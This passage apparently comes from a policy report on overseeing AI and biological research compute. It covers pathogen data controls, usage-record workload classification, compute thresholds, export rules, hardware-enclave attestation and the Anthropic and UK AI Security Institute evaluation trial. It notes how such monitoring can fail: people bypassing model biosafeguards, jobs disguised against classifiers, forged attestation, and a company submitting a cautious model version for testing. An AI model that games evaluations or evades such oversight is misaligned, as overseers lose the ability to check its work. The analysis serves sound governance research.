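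Overly burdensome controls can also make misuse harder to spot. If honest researchers regularly evade a control, evading it is weak evidence of harmful intent. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that people had bypassed the biological safeguards on its models. The Congressional Research Service notes that Anthropic described these people as "working scientists" and did not claim that they meant any harm.

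Restricting data also slows scientists who would use it well. Defenders of the proposal reply that it would cover very little data. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast interview with Pannu, estimates the share at 1 per cent of biological data, and the new rules would apply only to data created in future. But that 1 per cent would include much of the data vaccine researchers want most. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, supports tiered access but says it is still unclear whether controls on human pathogens alone would be enough.

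A University of Virginia blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), raises the hardest case, because scientists around the world needed data on the new virus immediately. The proposal would lift restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, continuing outbreak, so they would not have applied for most of the pandemic. Restrictions could still have slowed research in the first weeks, when scientists needed the data to find out whether the outbreak was significant. A safer rule might open basic data automatically when doctors report an unexplained cluster of cases, and let a board decide later about measurements from laboratory-made variants.

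Researchers also have reason to worry about showing unpublished work to reviewers. Other virologists are best able to recognise a hazardous virology result, but some of them are competitors. Secret matching like SecureDNA's can protect a sequence, but a reviewer has to read about a project to judge its purpose. The July policy partly addresses this problem for its own reviews. Members must not have a conflict of interest, and institutions must protect sensitive information, for example through non-disclosure agreements.

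AI developers now make many of these decisions themselves. Pannu told Axios, in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), that no expert-backed guidance identifies the risky data, so some developers guess and voluntarily leave out viruses. Under the proposal, an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics would identify it instead. The proposal rejects long-term control by NIH because a body that funds research may be too close to the scientists it oversees. Researchers would classify their own data before collecting it, a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline, and anyone who disagreed could appeal to a separate body. The rules would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants.

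The deadlines and appeals address a real problem, since NIH committees can take months over requests for genetic data and their refusals are hard to challenge. Clear rules would help too, but the proposal defines every level above zero using "reasonably anticipated", the same phrase it criticises in earlier policies, which asked scientists whether an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. Under the proposal, the board would replace the phrase with specific virus families, types of data and quantities. Until that list exists, two committees could put the hospital group's file at different levels.

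Other countries would have to adopt similar rules, because one open copy is enough to undo a restriction. This could be difficult in the EU, where the EHDS rule on open databases might oblige a laboratory to publish measurements that an American one may analyse only inside a TRE.

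## What a compute provider can tell without reading the work

The controls proposed for pathogen data rely on people inside a TRE who can read the work. A machine's host often has less information. In a FRIDGE tenancy, Bristol agrees not to look at programs, data or results, but it still knows how many processors it lent, to whom, and for how long.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that records like these could support the regulation of AI. They propose that compute providers, the organisations that supply processors for AI work, should protect customers' models, keep records, verify what customers report, and cut off customers who break the rules. Their main technical claim is that a provider can tell, without seeing confidential code or data, how much computing a workload used and what type it was, such as training a large model or running a finished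 one.

The proposal is for frontier AI, where a few companies spend tens of millions of dollars or more on a single workload. Heim and colleagues accept that it is better suited to the risks of large-scale AI than to AI risks in general. A national research computer has many more users and much smaller jobs, so its operator can prove less from the same records.

The paper's US example was an executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report very large training runs and called for providers to report foreign customers who carried them out. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but the methods themselves are still available. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and considers providers' billing records usable now, along with workload classification when customers cooperate. Ansari rates identity checks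 as less ready, mainly because providers would have to coordinate them.

### What the records contain

Providers collect usage records to bill customers, fix faults and plan capacity. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that they often already had the measurements needed to classify workloads. A public research centre may not send bills, but it needs similar records to deduct hours from each project's allocation.

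The main signals are these:

| Signal | What it helps to show | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of processors supplied | The largest job the project could run | Every provider |
| Hours in use | With the number of processors, the most computing the project could have done | Every provider |
| Power draw | Whether the processors are busy or idle, and roughly how busy | Some providers |
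| Traffic between machines | Whether they are working on the same job, and how they divide it | Some providers |
| Traffic in and out of the cluster | Whether outside users or machines are taking part | Many providers, since some charge for it |
| Activity of processor cores and memory | Whether the job is training a model or running one | Some providers, but not easily if the customer controls all the software |
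| Operations at each level of numerical precision | Whether the job is AI or ordinary scientific computing, and how large it is | Few providers |
| Code, data and settings | What the model is learning, and from what | The customer |

A provider learns most by combining information about processor activity, network traffic and numerical precision. Training a large model tends to keep the processors busy at a steady rate, while the machines exchange data in a regular pattern and send little to the internet. When people use a finished model, activity usually rises and falls with demand, and data regularly moves in and out. A climate simulation can also keep a machine busy for days, but most scientific computing uses more precise numbers than AI does.

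A tenancy hides some of this information even if nobody intends it to. Every FRIDGE tenancy communicates only with its home TRE, so the lack of internet traffic doesn't distinguish a training run from any other job.

### How accurately software can classify a job

The usual accuracy figure, 95 per cent, comes from MIT's Supercloud system, where researchers released detailed readings from more than 3,000 jobs that used AI processors. Heim and colleagues report that Weiss and colleagues trained software on these readings in 2022, and that it distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with that accuracy. Ansari still cited the figure in April 2026. Other groups reached similar accuracy with other kinds of supercomputer jobs, in some cases from power draw alone.

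Heim and colleagues give three reasons why the classifiers' test results may not carry over to a commercial data centre. The researchers mostly ran the example jobs themselves, so the software and data were probably more uniform than real customers' would be. They also tested few combinations and sizes of hardware. Finally, a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if each false alarm goes to a regulator. On a machine that runs 2,000 jobs a week, that rate would mean about 100 wrong labels. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who try to disguise their work.

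Ansari is also more doubtful about power readings. Alone, they can't distinguish AI training from climate or molecular simulations, and no published study shows how often they raise false alarms. The successful experiments may have had an easier task because they used detailed readings from a limited set of known programs. BLOOM, a large open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, or a steady 150 kilowatts. That load might stand out in an office building, but climate and molecular simulations on a national supercomputer can draw as much.

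A research centre has an advantage over a commercial provider because its users have already described their projects to get time on the machine. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask customers to declare what they are running, check the declarations with a classifier, and investigate when the result is unclear. At a university, the investigation could begin with an email to the researcher, so a mistake by the classifier would do little harm.

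Suppose the hospital group in the invented project says it needs three weeks to train its severity model. Training stops on schedule, but the processors stay busy for another two months in a pattern typical of running a finished model. The team may be testing the model on patients it kept out of the training data, which is good practice. Someone could also be using the model to rank thousands of altered viral sequences. The host can't tell which from the pattern, but it can ask the hospital group what the model is being used for.

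Even a perfect classifier would not show what the work is about. Foresight, an ordinary chatbot, and the protein models from Maiwald and colleagues were all trained in much the same way, so a classifier might correctly label all three jobs "training a language model."

### How much computing 10,000 hours can buy

Heim and colleagues call the measurement of a job's size compute accounting. The simplest method needs only the records a provider uses for billing:

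operations = processor-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that a job achieves. It is always below 100 per cent because processors spend some time waiting for data.

An entry-level award on Isambard-AI can be as large as 10,000 processor-hours. Each processor can perform about 989 trillion operations a second with the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. If utilisation is 40 per cent, the award buys

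10,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10²² operations.

Under the 2023 executive order, developers had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. The award could cover about a seventh of the computing needed to reach the biological threshold.

The utilisation figure is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even at 100 per cent, the total would be 3.6 × 10²². Using 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the processor's peak speed, which would raise the total to about 7.1 × 10²². The host can therefore be confident, without opening a file, that the project did not exceed the threshold with this award.

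The same arithmetic shows how the whole of Isambard-AI, with its 5,448 processors, compares with the lines governments have drawn:

| Line | Operations | Time for the whole machine at 40 per cent utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order, biological-sequence models | 10²³ | 13 hours |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models presumed to pose systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 54 days |
| 2023 US order, all models | 10²⁶ | About 18 months |

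Bristol would almost certainly notice a project that used the whole machine for 18 months, or even for 54 days. But a project could reach the biological threshold with a tenth of the machine in less than a week.

But to apply the biological threshold, a host would also have to know what kind of data was used for training. Heim and colleagues list this among the things providers can't currently verify without seeing the customer's code or data, and they call for more research on recognising biological sequences in particular. A host could show from its own records that a job used more than 10²³ operations without knowing whether the lower biological threshold applied.

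Hosts' usage records would still help check what developers report. Ansari points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own computing figures, with no independent technical way to verify them. The total hours a host records for a project are an upper limit on any single training run in that project. A project that used 10,000 hours might have trained one model or several hundred, but it can't have trained one that needed 50,000 hours on that machine.

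More detailed measurements can narrow the estimate. Processors have counters that record how many instructions they carry out, and a provider can also measure how much data moves to and from memory. However, the instruction count can include operations that were not part of the job, so it is also an upper limit.

These totals don't show whether a job is dangerous. Maiwald and colleagues spent less than $80 on computing time to restore the virus-related abilities that filtering had removed from a protein model. At $2 an hour to rent a processor, $80 buys 40 hours, or about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. This is less than a thousandth of the biological line, because the researchers started with an already trained model and needed only to add the missing knowledge. At Isambard-AI's speed, Foresight's 768 processor-hours would come to about 1 per cent of the line.

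Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because one low enough to catch the $80 job would also catch a large share of ordinary student projects. Isambard-AI can supply about 130,000 processor-hours a day, enough for more than 3,000 jobs of 40 processor-hours each. Compute thresholds make sense for general-purpose models because new abilities, and the risks they bring, tend to appear first in the models that use the most computing. For a small model trained on hazardous measurements of viruses, controlling the data makes more sense.

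### One university account, many people

Banks must find out who their customers are and, for risky ones, who ultimately owns them. Heim and colleagues want compute providers to do the same for customers who can train frontier models. Providers already hold names, payment details, internet addresses and times of access. For the largest customers, Heim and colleagues suggest checks like those banks make on high-risk clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on the owners. These checks are practical because few companies need that much computing.

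A university would easily pass an ownership check, but the provider would learn nothing from it about the people submitting jobs. A professor may hold the allocation while doctoral students, visitors and partners at other institutions submit the jobs, and the group's members may change every year. The American ACCESS programme relies on the lead researcher to vet these people. In a FRIDGE tenancy, the TRE operator manages the users, so the host's customer is an organisation such as the hospital group.

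At UK Biobank, unregistered people used their colleagues' accounts. A compute provider that checked only the institution would not have noticed this.

Individual logins would help, especially if the host kept usage records for each person as well as each project. Staff might then notice an account that was active day and night, or one in use from two countries at once. In a tenancy, the operator would have to keep these records. Bristol's ordinary access terms suggest a way to obtain them, because the university can ask for information to verify compliance. The strictest checks would be hard to justify for thousands of students with small allocations, and would be better saved for projects that want a large share of the machine or plan to use hazardous data.

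### The November 2026 chip rule

For almost 18 years, the United States did not treat renting out a computer as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, took this position in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced American chip without a licence could therefore use one remotely in another country.

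*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, narrows this gap. BIS says the rule aims to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS will consider applications case by case.

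Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is working on. For a processor like those in Isambard-AI, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 processors, and Isambard-AI has seven times that many.

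A data centre operator that wants to stay within the rule has to find out:

- where each customer has its headquarters
- where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, and who owns or controls the customer directly or indirectly
- how much computing all its Chinese and other covered customers can use in total, including at other data centres that are linked to operate as one
- whether any of this changes after the chips arrive, since the licence requirement also applies to later changes of use.

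Operators that already supplied this much computing to covered companies have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

The questions about ownership have precedents. Earlier BIS guidance told chip sellers that it was a warning sign if a cloud provider could not confirm that its users were headquartered outside China. In June, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), a legal briefing, advised exporters to trace their customers' ultimate owners wherever those customers operated. The new rule extends this scrutiny to people who use the chips without buying them.

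Almost everything on the list concerns who the customer is. The rule has one exception that depends on the type of work, for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. An operator that relies on this exception needs evidence of what its customer runs, which ownership records can't provide.

It is unclear whether the rule covers public research computers. BIS's summary mentions neither universities nor research machines. The control applies to overseas data centres "wherever located", which seems broad enough to include a British supercomputer with American chips. The summary describes the customers of concern as "companies", but BIS's more detailed explanation uses the broader word "entity", which could include a Chinese university. A Chinese doctoral student at Bristol would presumably count as part of a British institution. A joint project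 with a Chinese firm is harder to classify, because the rule covers computing provided "for" a company as well as to it.

Most research projects should fall below the threshold. To reach it, Bristol would have to give covered companies access to about one in seven of its processors, far more than an entry-level award provides. The paperwork may be harder to avoid, because anyone who sells advanced American chips for the planned expansion of the AIRR has a reason to ask who will use them. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so universities still have time to ask for a clear answer.

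The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the recipient is a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. A supplier would therefore generally need a licence to send these chips to a public research centre in Singapore, even if all the centre's users were local.

### What usage records reveal about researchers

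Usage records are less sensitive than patient records, but they can still reveal a lot about someone's work. A rival may infer from a sudden jump in processor-hours that a laboratory has found something worth scaling up. The size and timing of a training run can suggest when a start-up will launch a product. Login times show when individual people work, and their internet addresses show roughly where they are. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that chips designed to report on their own use could enable government surveillance and expose trade secrets. Ordinary usage records carry a milder form of both risks.

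Heim and colleagues recommend giving governments combined, anonymous figures for general policy and keeping detailed records confidential unless an investigation requires them. Anonymity may be difficult on a national research computer. If only one virology project used more than 1,000 processors last month, leaving its name out of the published figures won't hide it from other virologists. Output checkers in a TRE have the same problem with small groups of patients, and merging categories would help here too.

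Sending records abroad adds a legal problem. Heim and colleagues note that Europe's highest court has struck down two successive arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States because they did not adequately protect Europeans' privacy. They suggest that providers could instead report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based. For a British research centre, the UK government would receive the details and decide what to share with the US government.

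Confidential computing can hide the contents of the work, but the host still has to assign the machines, supply the electricity and carry the encrypted traffic. The host therefore still knows how many processors a project used and for how long, so the calculation for the 10,000-hour award would be the same. It may also be able to guess the type of job from power and traffic patterns.

The most detailed readings can become side channels that leak secrets from inside a hardware enclave. A host that wants to recognise training runs may therefore want finer readings than a hospital that wants to protect its patients. Average power over each minute might be enough to spot a steady training run while revealing much less than thousands of readings a second. A centre could keep processor counts and hours for as long as auditors need them and delete the finer readings after a few weeks, unless its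 staff have opened an inquiry.

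## Hardware enclaves: the Anthropic and UK AI Security Institute test

Usage records show how much computing a project used, but not which program it ran. Attestation can show that, because the chip signs a statement of which software is running in a hardware enclave. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the UK AI Safety Institute, tried this with OpenMined, the non-profit that makes PySyft. They wanted to know whether the institute could test a company's model without seeing it or showing the company the test.

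### How attestation works

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (a security firm later renamed Irregular) and Anthropic, sets out a design for inference, which means running a finished model. The design is for three parties with different secrets and interests: the model owner, the data owner, and the provider of the machines.

Suppose a hospital wants to use a company's model on patient notes, and the model runs on a cloud provider's machine. The company stores the model there in encrypted form and keeps the key elsewhere. In simplified form, the key reaches the machine like this:

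1. The parties read the source code of the program that will load the model, and agree on it. They compile it and calculate its measurement, a long number derived from the finished file. With a method called SHA-384, the number has 384 binary digits, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different number. The parties record the approved value, m*.
2. The provider starts the program in a hardware enclave. The hardware measures what it loads, including the start-up software, the operating system and the program, and arrives at a value m. (Real systems keep a separate value for each layer.)
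3. The program creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, p, but only the private key can unlock it, and the private key never leaves the hardware enclave.
4. The hardware signs a document that contains m and p, using a secret key built into the platform.
5. A verifier checks the signature and checks that m = m*. Here the verifier is a key-management service, which holds the key to the model.
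6. If both checks succeed, the service locks the model's key with p and sends it. If either fails, it sends nothing.
7. The program unlocks the key and decrypts the model inside the hardware enclave.

The signed document has to include p. Otherwise the provider could show the service a genuine document, ask it to lock the model's key with the provider's own public key, and then unlock it outside the enclave.

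The hospital can protect its notes in the same way. Its software checks the signed document and encrypts the notes with p, so only the approved program can read them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a weaker arrangement in which the provider decrypts the notes and passes them on. The model still stays secret, but the hospital has to trust the provider.

A measurement is only a number, so the parties also need to know that it belongs to the code they read. If the company alone compiles the program, the hospital can't be sure that nobody added a line that copies the notes. One solution is a reproducible build, in which the parties compile the same code separately and compare the results. The verifier must also stop accepting old versions, because an attacker could start a previously approved version with a known flaw, pass attestation, and then use the flaw to steal the data.

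The design includes a recommendation to log each time the service releases the key. For the riskiest models, the owner could keep the service offline until someone has a reason to run the model. A custodian of hazardous biological data could use these features to let another laboratory run a model without sharing the weights. The log would show when someone started a copy, but not what they asked it.

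### Extending protection to the GPU

Protecting a computer's main processor is not enough, because the data also has to travel to a separate graphics processor (GPU) and back. An operator can attach an ordinary GPU to a hardware enclave on the main processor, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is "not airtight", since the data is unencrypted as it travels between the two.

NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with built-in support for confidential computing. It works with a main processor that treats a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, as the hardware enclave. The GPU starts in a confidential mode and produces its own attestation report. The two chips then set up shared keys and encrypt everything they send each other.

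*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) points out that the H100 encrypts neither its memory nor its links to other GPUs, and that NVIDIA addressed this in the next generation, Blackwell. A supercomputing centre that owns suitable GPUs also needs main processors with the right features before it can use confidential computing. For the H100, *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) lists an AMD or Intel processor with its own protected mode among the requirements.

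Confidential mode also removes some readings that could help a host classify workloads. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that NVIDIA deliberately disables detailed timing and profiling in this mode because they could leak secrets. The host can still measure power, but confidential mode may change that reading too. In one of the paper's tests, the same model drew 687 watts normally and 543 watts in confidential mode, because the GPU spent more time waiting. A classifier trained on ordinary jobs might therefore mislabel confidential ones.

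### The 2024 trial

The trial was a rehearsal that used no secret models or data. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old open model, in place of its own. The institute hosted five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of a confidential test. Each organisation ran PySyft on its own machines, and a third copy of PySyft ran in a hardware enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an H100 GPU.

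The evaluation went through five steps:

1. Each organisation placed its asset on its own server, next to a mock version.
2. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mock versions. The researcher then submitted it with policies on what could go in, what could come out and how the code would run.
3. Both organisations read the code and the policies, and signed the code if they approved. They could also check the attestation of the hardware enclave for themselves.
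4. The two servers sent the real assets to the hardware enclave through encrypted channels. The code ran, and only the researcher who had started the job received the result.
5. The system shut down the hardware enclave and removed whatever was left in it.

With everyone on the same call, writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The machines took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to transfer the assets, run the code and return the result. People spent the rest, about 96 per cent of the time, writing and approving the evaluation.

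Trask and colleagues consider this the main finding, and want future research to find ways to avoid the half-hour process. A faster process would help an institute with hundreds of tests to run, but the review is also the only step at which anyone considers what the computation is for. The review would probably take longer with real secrets, since each side would have to look for code that leaks its weights or its questions. In the trial, the researcher could use any Python package, and each package adds more code to trust.

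No step failed outright, but the trial exposed several weaknesses:

- The model's architecture, meaning its internal design, was visible to the outside researcher. This didn't matter for GPT-2, but a company would want to hide it for an unreleased model.
- Participants had to deal with too much technical detail. They wanted something as simple as the lock icon that web browsers show for a secure connection.
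- The trial used a tiny model and test. Trask and colleagues left open how to schedule large jobs on many GPUs, follow their progress and divide the cost.
- In a large cluster, the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary information about a model.

A lock icon showing that the approved program was running would make the system easier to use, but users might wrongly take it to mean that the program was safe or its purpose acceptable.

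The trial is evidence that two organisations can agree on a computation and run it. It didn't test whether the protection would survive an attack, because nobody tried to steal GPT-2 or the five rows. Trask and colleagues also planned to assess the bureaucratic burden by how long each organisation took to gather its approvals, but they give no figure. For a government institute and a company with real secrets, legal and security approval could easily take longer than everything else.

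OpenMined later helped to run the same kind of test with real secrets. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two evaluations of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in hardware enclaves on Google's cloud. AVERI, an organisation that works on auditing AI, used unpublished prompts from MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute then used its own prompts. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers. This is much stronger evidence that companies will accept the method, although the evaluators were testing Google's model on Google's own cloud.

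In March 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, also agreed to work with OpenMined on evaluations in which the data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026).

### How much slower confidential GPUs are

Trask and colleagues cite a performance loss of less than 5 per cent for confidential GPUs. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that the loss can be that small but can also be much larger. Wang, Waqas and Smith of Anonym, part of Mozilla, tested two language models on a rented H100 and found losses several times as large as in the best results (*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, 2026).

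| Study | Hardware | Job | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Running a language model | 4–8% less text per second, with smaller losses for larger batches and inputs |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Running two language models at a steady rate of requests | 15% and 17% less text per second; the first token arrives 22–28% later |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Switching between several language models | 31–41% fewer requests completed |
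| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight Blackwell B200s | Running a large model with tuned software | About 1.5–3% less text per second |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Running a model with standard software | 34–39% less text per second |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training a model with 16-bit numbers, or a tuned model of another design | Each step takes 11–13% longer |

The table gives losses as a share of normal speed. Wang and colleagues divide by the slower speed, so they report larger gaps, of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business with an interest in low figures, but they publish the bad results alongside the good ones and trace the difference to specific causes.

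One cause is the stream of instructions from the main processor to the GPU. Confidential mode encrypts these, which adds about 12 microseconds to each. In one test, a standard program sent about 185 instructions for every step of text generation, so the delay was

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

on a step that normally took 4.5 milliseconds. The program produced a third less text as a result. If software bundles the instructions and sends them together, most of this delay disappears. In an artificial test, bundling cut the extra time from 141 per cent to 4 per cent.

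Standard software can also lose time collecting its results. Normally the GPU starts on the next piece of text while the last piece travels back to the main processor, but in confidential mode it must wait for the transfer to finish. Asad and Grunseid changed the software to avoid this wait, and the loss on a single GPU fell below 1 per cent in most tests.

Loading a model is slow for a different reason. In their tests, data moved from the main processor to the GPU at 3.5 to 10 gigabytes a second with encryption and 51.6 without it. A 16-gigabyte model would therefore take 1.6 to 4.6 seconds to transfer instead of 0.3. This hardly matters if the model then runs all day, but Martínez Ibarra and colleagues kept swapping models in and out of one GPU, so they faced the delay repeatedly. A hospital with a separate model for each department could have the same problem.

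Training slows down mainly because the GPUs must constantly share their results, and encrypting the links between them reduces the links' capacity by roughly 10 to 18 per cent. Better software can't remove this loss. Training with 8-bit numbers slowed down more, with each step taking 24 per cent longer, because the calculations were quicker and communication took up a larger share of the time.

These losses would be tolerable for many medical projects. Foresight trained on eight GPUs for four days. If confidential mode had added 11 to 13 per cent to the training time, as it did for the eight B200s, the run would have taken about half a day longer.

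### Training across several machines

Confidential computing is harder when a model is too large for one machine. On the Blackwell system that Asad and Grunseid tested, confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card. Data must go from the GPU to its main processor, across the network to another main processor, and then to the other GPU, with encryption along the way. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much time this adds. Fast direct transfers between machines are one of the main attractions of a supercomputer, and a confidential tenancy on hardware like this would lose them, although FRIDGE's developers in Bristol had worked to preserve them.

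Even within one machine, support for running several GPUs together in a protected mode is recent. Earlier NVIDIA release notes list this support for eight H100-generation GPUs, but only single-GPU support for Blackwell. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid could run eight Blackwell GPUs together in this mode.

NVIDIA's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes it as a "unified security domain" of 72 GPUs, 36 main processors and the links between them. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the system has entered production. The programme for June's Confidential Computing Summit (2026) included a talk on NVIDIA's multi-node solution and how to attest dozens of chips as one system.

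NVIDIA now offers training across many GPUs in a protected rack on its latest hardware, but on the H100 and B200 the practical limit for fast training is one machine. None of the studies in the table measured a confidential training run that spanned several machines. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says that current efforts focus mainly on inference, and that the industry has no common standard for attestation across different makers' chips.

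A protected rack of 72 GPUs is large enough to matter for oversight. If the GPUs were as fast as Isambard-AI's and ran at 40 per cent utilisation, the rack would reach the old US reporting threshold for biological models in about six weeks, and Rubin GPUs are faster.

### What a matching measurement proves

Successful attestation gives the verifier good evidence that a genuine chip started the approved software, and that this software holds the private key matching p. It does not show that the software is free of faults, that the data is what its owner claims, or how anyone will use the results.

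The evidence also covers only what the hardware measured at the start. A file that the program opens later does not affect m unless the system is designed to measure that file too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic take advantage of this by keeping their loading program generic, so that it can run many models without frequent changes. A match then shows only that the approved loader ran, not which model it loaded. In OpenMined's trial, the evaluation code likewise arrived after PySyft was running, and both organisations had to approve it separately.

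Suppose the hospital group in the invented project trains its severity model in a hardware enclave, and the supercomputing centre asks for attestation. The program is a general training toolkit, so m would be the same whatever data the team used. The centre could ask for a fingerprint of the data file to confirm that it is the one the hospital's committee approved, but a fingerprint doesn't reveal what the data means or how anyone will use the model. Attestation alone can't check general workloads like this one, though researchers have proposed further ways to check them.

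A fixed evaluation is much easier to judge. Its program asks a model a fixed list of questions, marks the answers and returns a score. Anyone who reads the program can learn nearly everything about its purpose, and the enclave shuts down before anyone can use the model for something else. If m matches, the agreed test ran.

Knowing which program ran still doesn't fully establish its purpose. An attacker could use a score on dangerous biology questions to choose a model. A company could also supply an unusually cautious version of its model for the test and sell a different one, and attestation would still confirm that the test ran correctly. To detect this, the institute would need to compare a fingerprint of the tested weights with one from the model that customers use.

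Custodians can make attestation more informative by approving narrower programs. If the hospital group ran only its one-patient-at-a-time forecasting service, the ministry could learn a good deal from a match about how people could use the model. This approach is less flexible, because every change to the program would need a new review and a new approved value. That is reasonable for a finished service but would be exhausting for a team that rewrites its training code every day.

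Strong privacy can also remove evidence of misuse. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the data's owner should be able to confirm that the program does not save or log its data for anyone to read later. A hospital would want this for its patients' notes. But if a user asked the model for help with a weapon, the company would have no log of the conversation to examine. Gekker and colleagues mention that organisations are also unsure how to respond to a security incident when they can't inspect the enclave. Safety checks could run inside the enclave as part of the approved program, though everyone would have to agree on what those checks report and to whom.

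### Who the parties still have to trust

In the trial, Anthropic and the institute could protect their files without trusting Microsoft's administrators, but they had to trust AMD and NVIDIA to design secure chips and guard the keys used to sign attestations. Anyone who stole one of these keys could forge a valid attestation for any program. NVIDIA and Microsoft also ran the services that checked the attestations. Trask and colleagues point out that anyone could run such a service, but the parties must trust whoever does.

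They also depended on firmware, the low-level software built into the chips and the machines around them. A flaw there could let the host read protected memory or produce a false measurement, and an attacker could plant such a flaw before the machine is delivered. Customers can also weaken the protection through poor settings. Wang and colleagues, for example, ran their speed tests with Secure Boot, a check on start-up software, switched off, and did not claim that their set-up was fully secure. The verifier therefore has to check how a rented machine is configured, even if it is labelled "confidential".

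Physical custody is the hardest assumption for a public computing centre, because the host that must not see the data has the machine in its building. Researchers have published physical attacks that broke guarantees of this kind. The industry's standing answer, from the Confidential Computing Consortium, is that long, invasive attacks on a chip are out of scope. That offers little reassurance to the owner of a secret that attackers would work hard to get. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite RAND's advice that hardware enclaves for the most dangerous models should include protection against physical attacks.

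It therefore matters who hosts the machine. Trask and colleagues say that either party to an evaluation could host the hardware enclave. But the host would have physical access to the machine, and so the best opportunity to extract the other party's secret, whether that is the institute's questions or the company's model. A third party with no interest in either secret, such as Microsoft in the trial, is a safer host.

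A national supercomputing centre is in a similar position with patient records. It has little to gain from stealing them, and guards, locks and cameras can limit what a dishonest employee does. The laboratory workstations in the TRUSTEE proposal would need to resist physical attack much better than hardware in a guarded machine room does, because a researcher could be alone with one for weeks.

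## Proposals to check a workload's use without exposing it

Attestation can confirm that an approved program ran, but a general training program can serve many purposes. To find out whether the work fits its description, somebody normally has to read it. Several research groups propose having a checking program read it instead. Both sides would agree on the checking program in advance. It would examine the confidential work in a protected place and release only a short verdict, such as "pass" or "flag".

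In the invented hospital project, the ministry might want to know whether the training job does anything that the approved application doesn't describe. A check would go through five steps:

1. The ministry and the hospital group agree on the question, the checking program and the possible verdicts, and both sign.
2. The hospital group hands over a digital fingerprint of its code, data and model. It keeps the originals, but can't swap them later without changing the fingerprint.
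3. The checking program confirms that the originals match the fingerprint, then examines them.
4. A simple filter blocks everything except the verdict.
5. If the verdict is a flag, the parties follow a procedure they agreed on beforehand.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* adds random challenges to this scheme. The verifier holds only signed fingerprints and can later choose a random part of the evidence for examination. The owner doesn't know in advance which part will be chosen, so all of it has to be correct.

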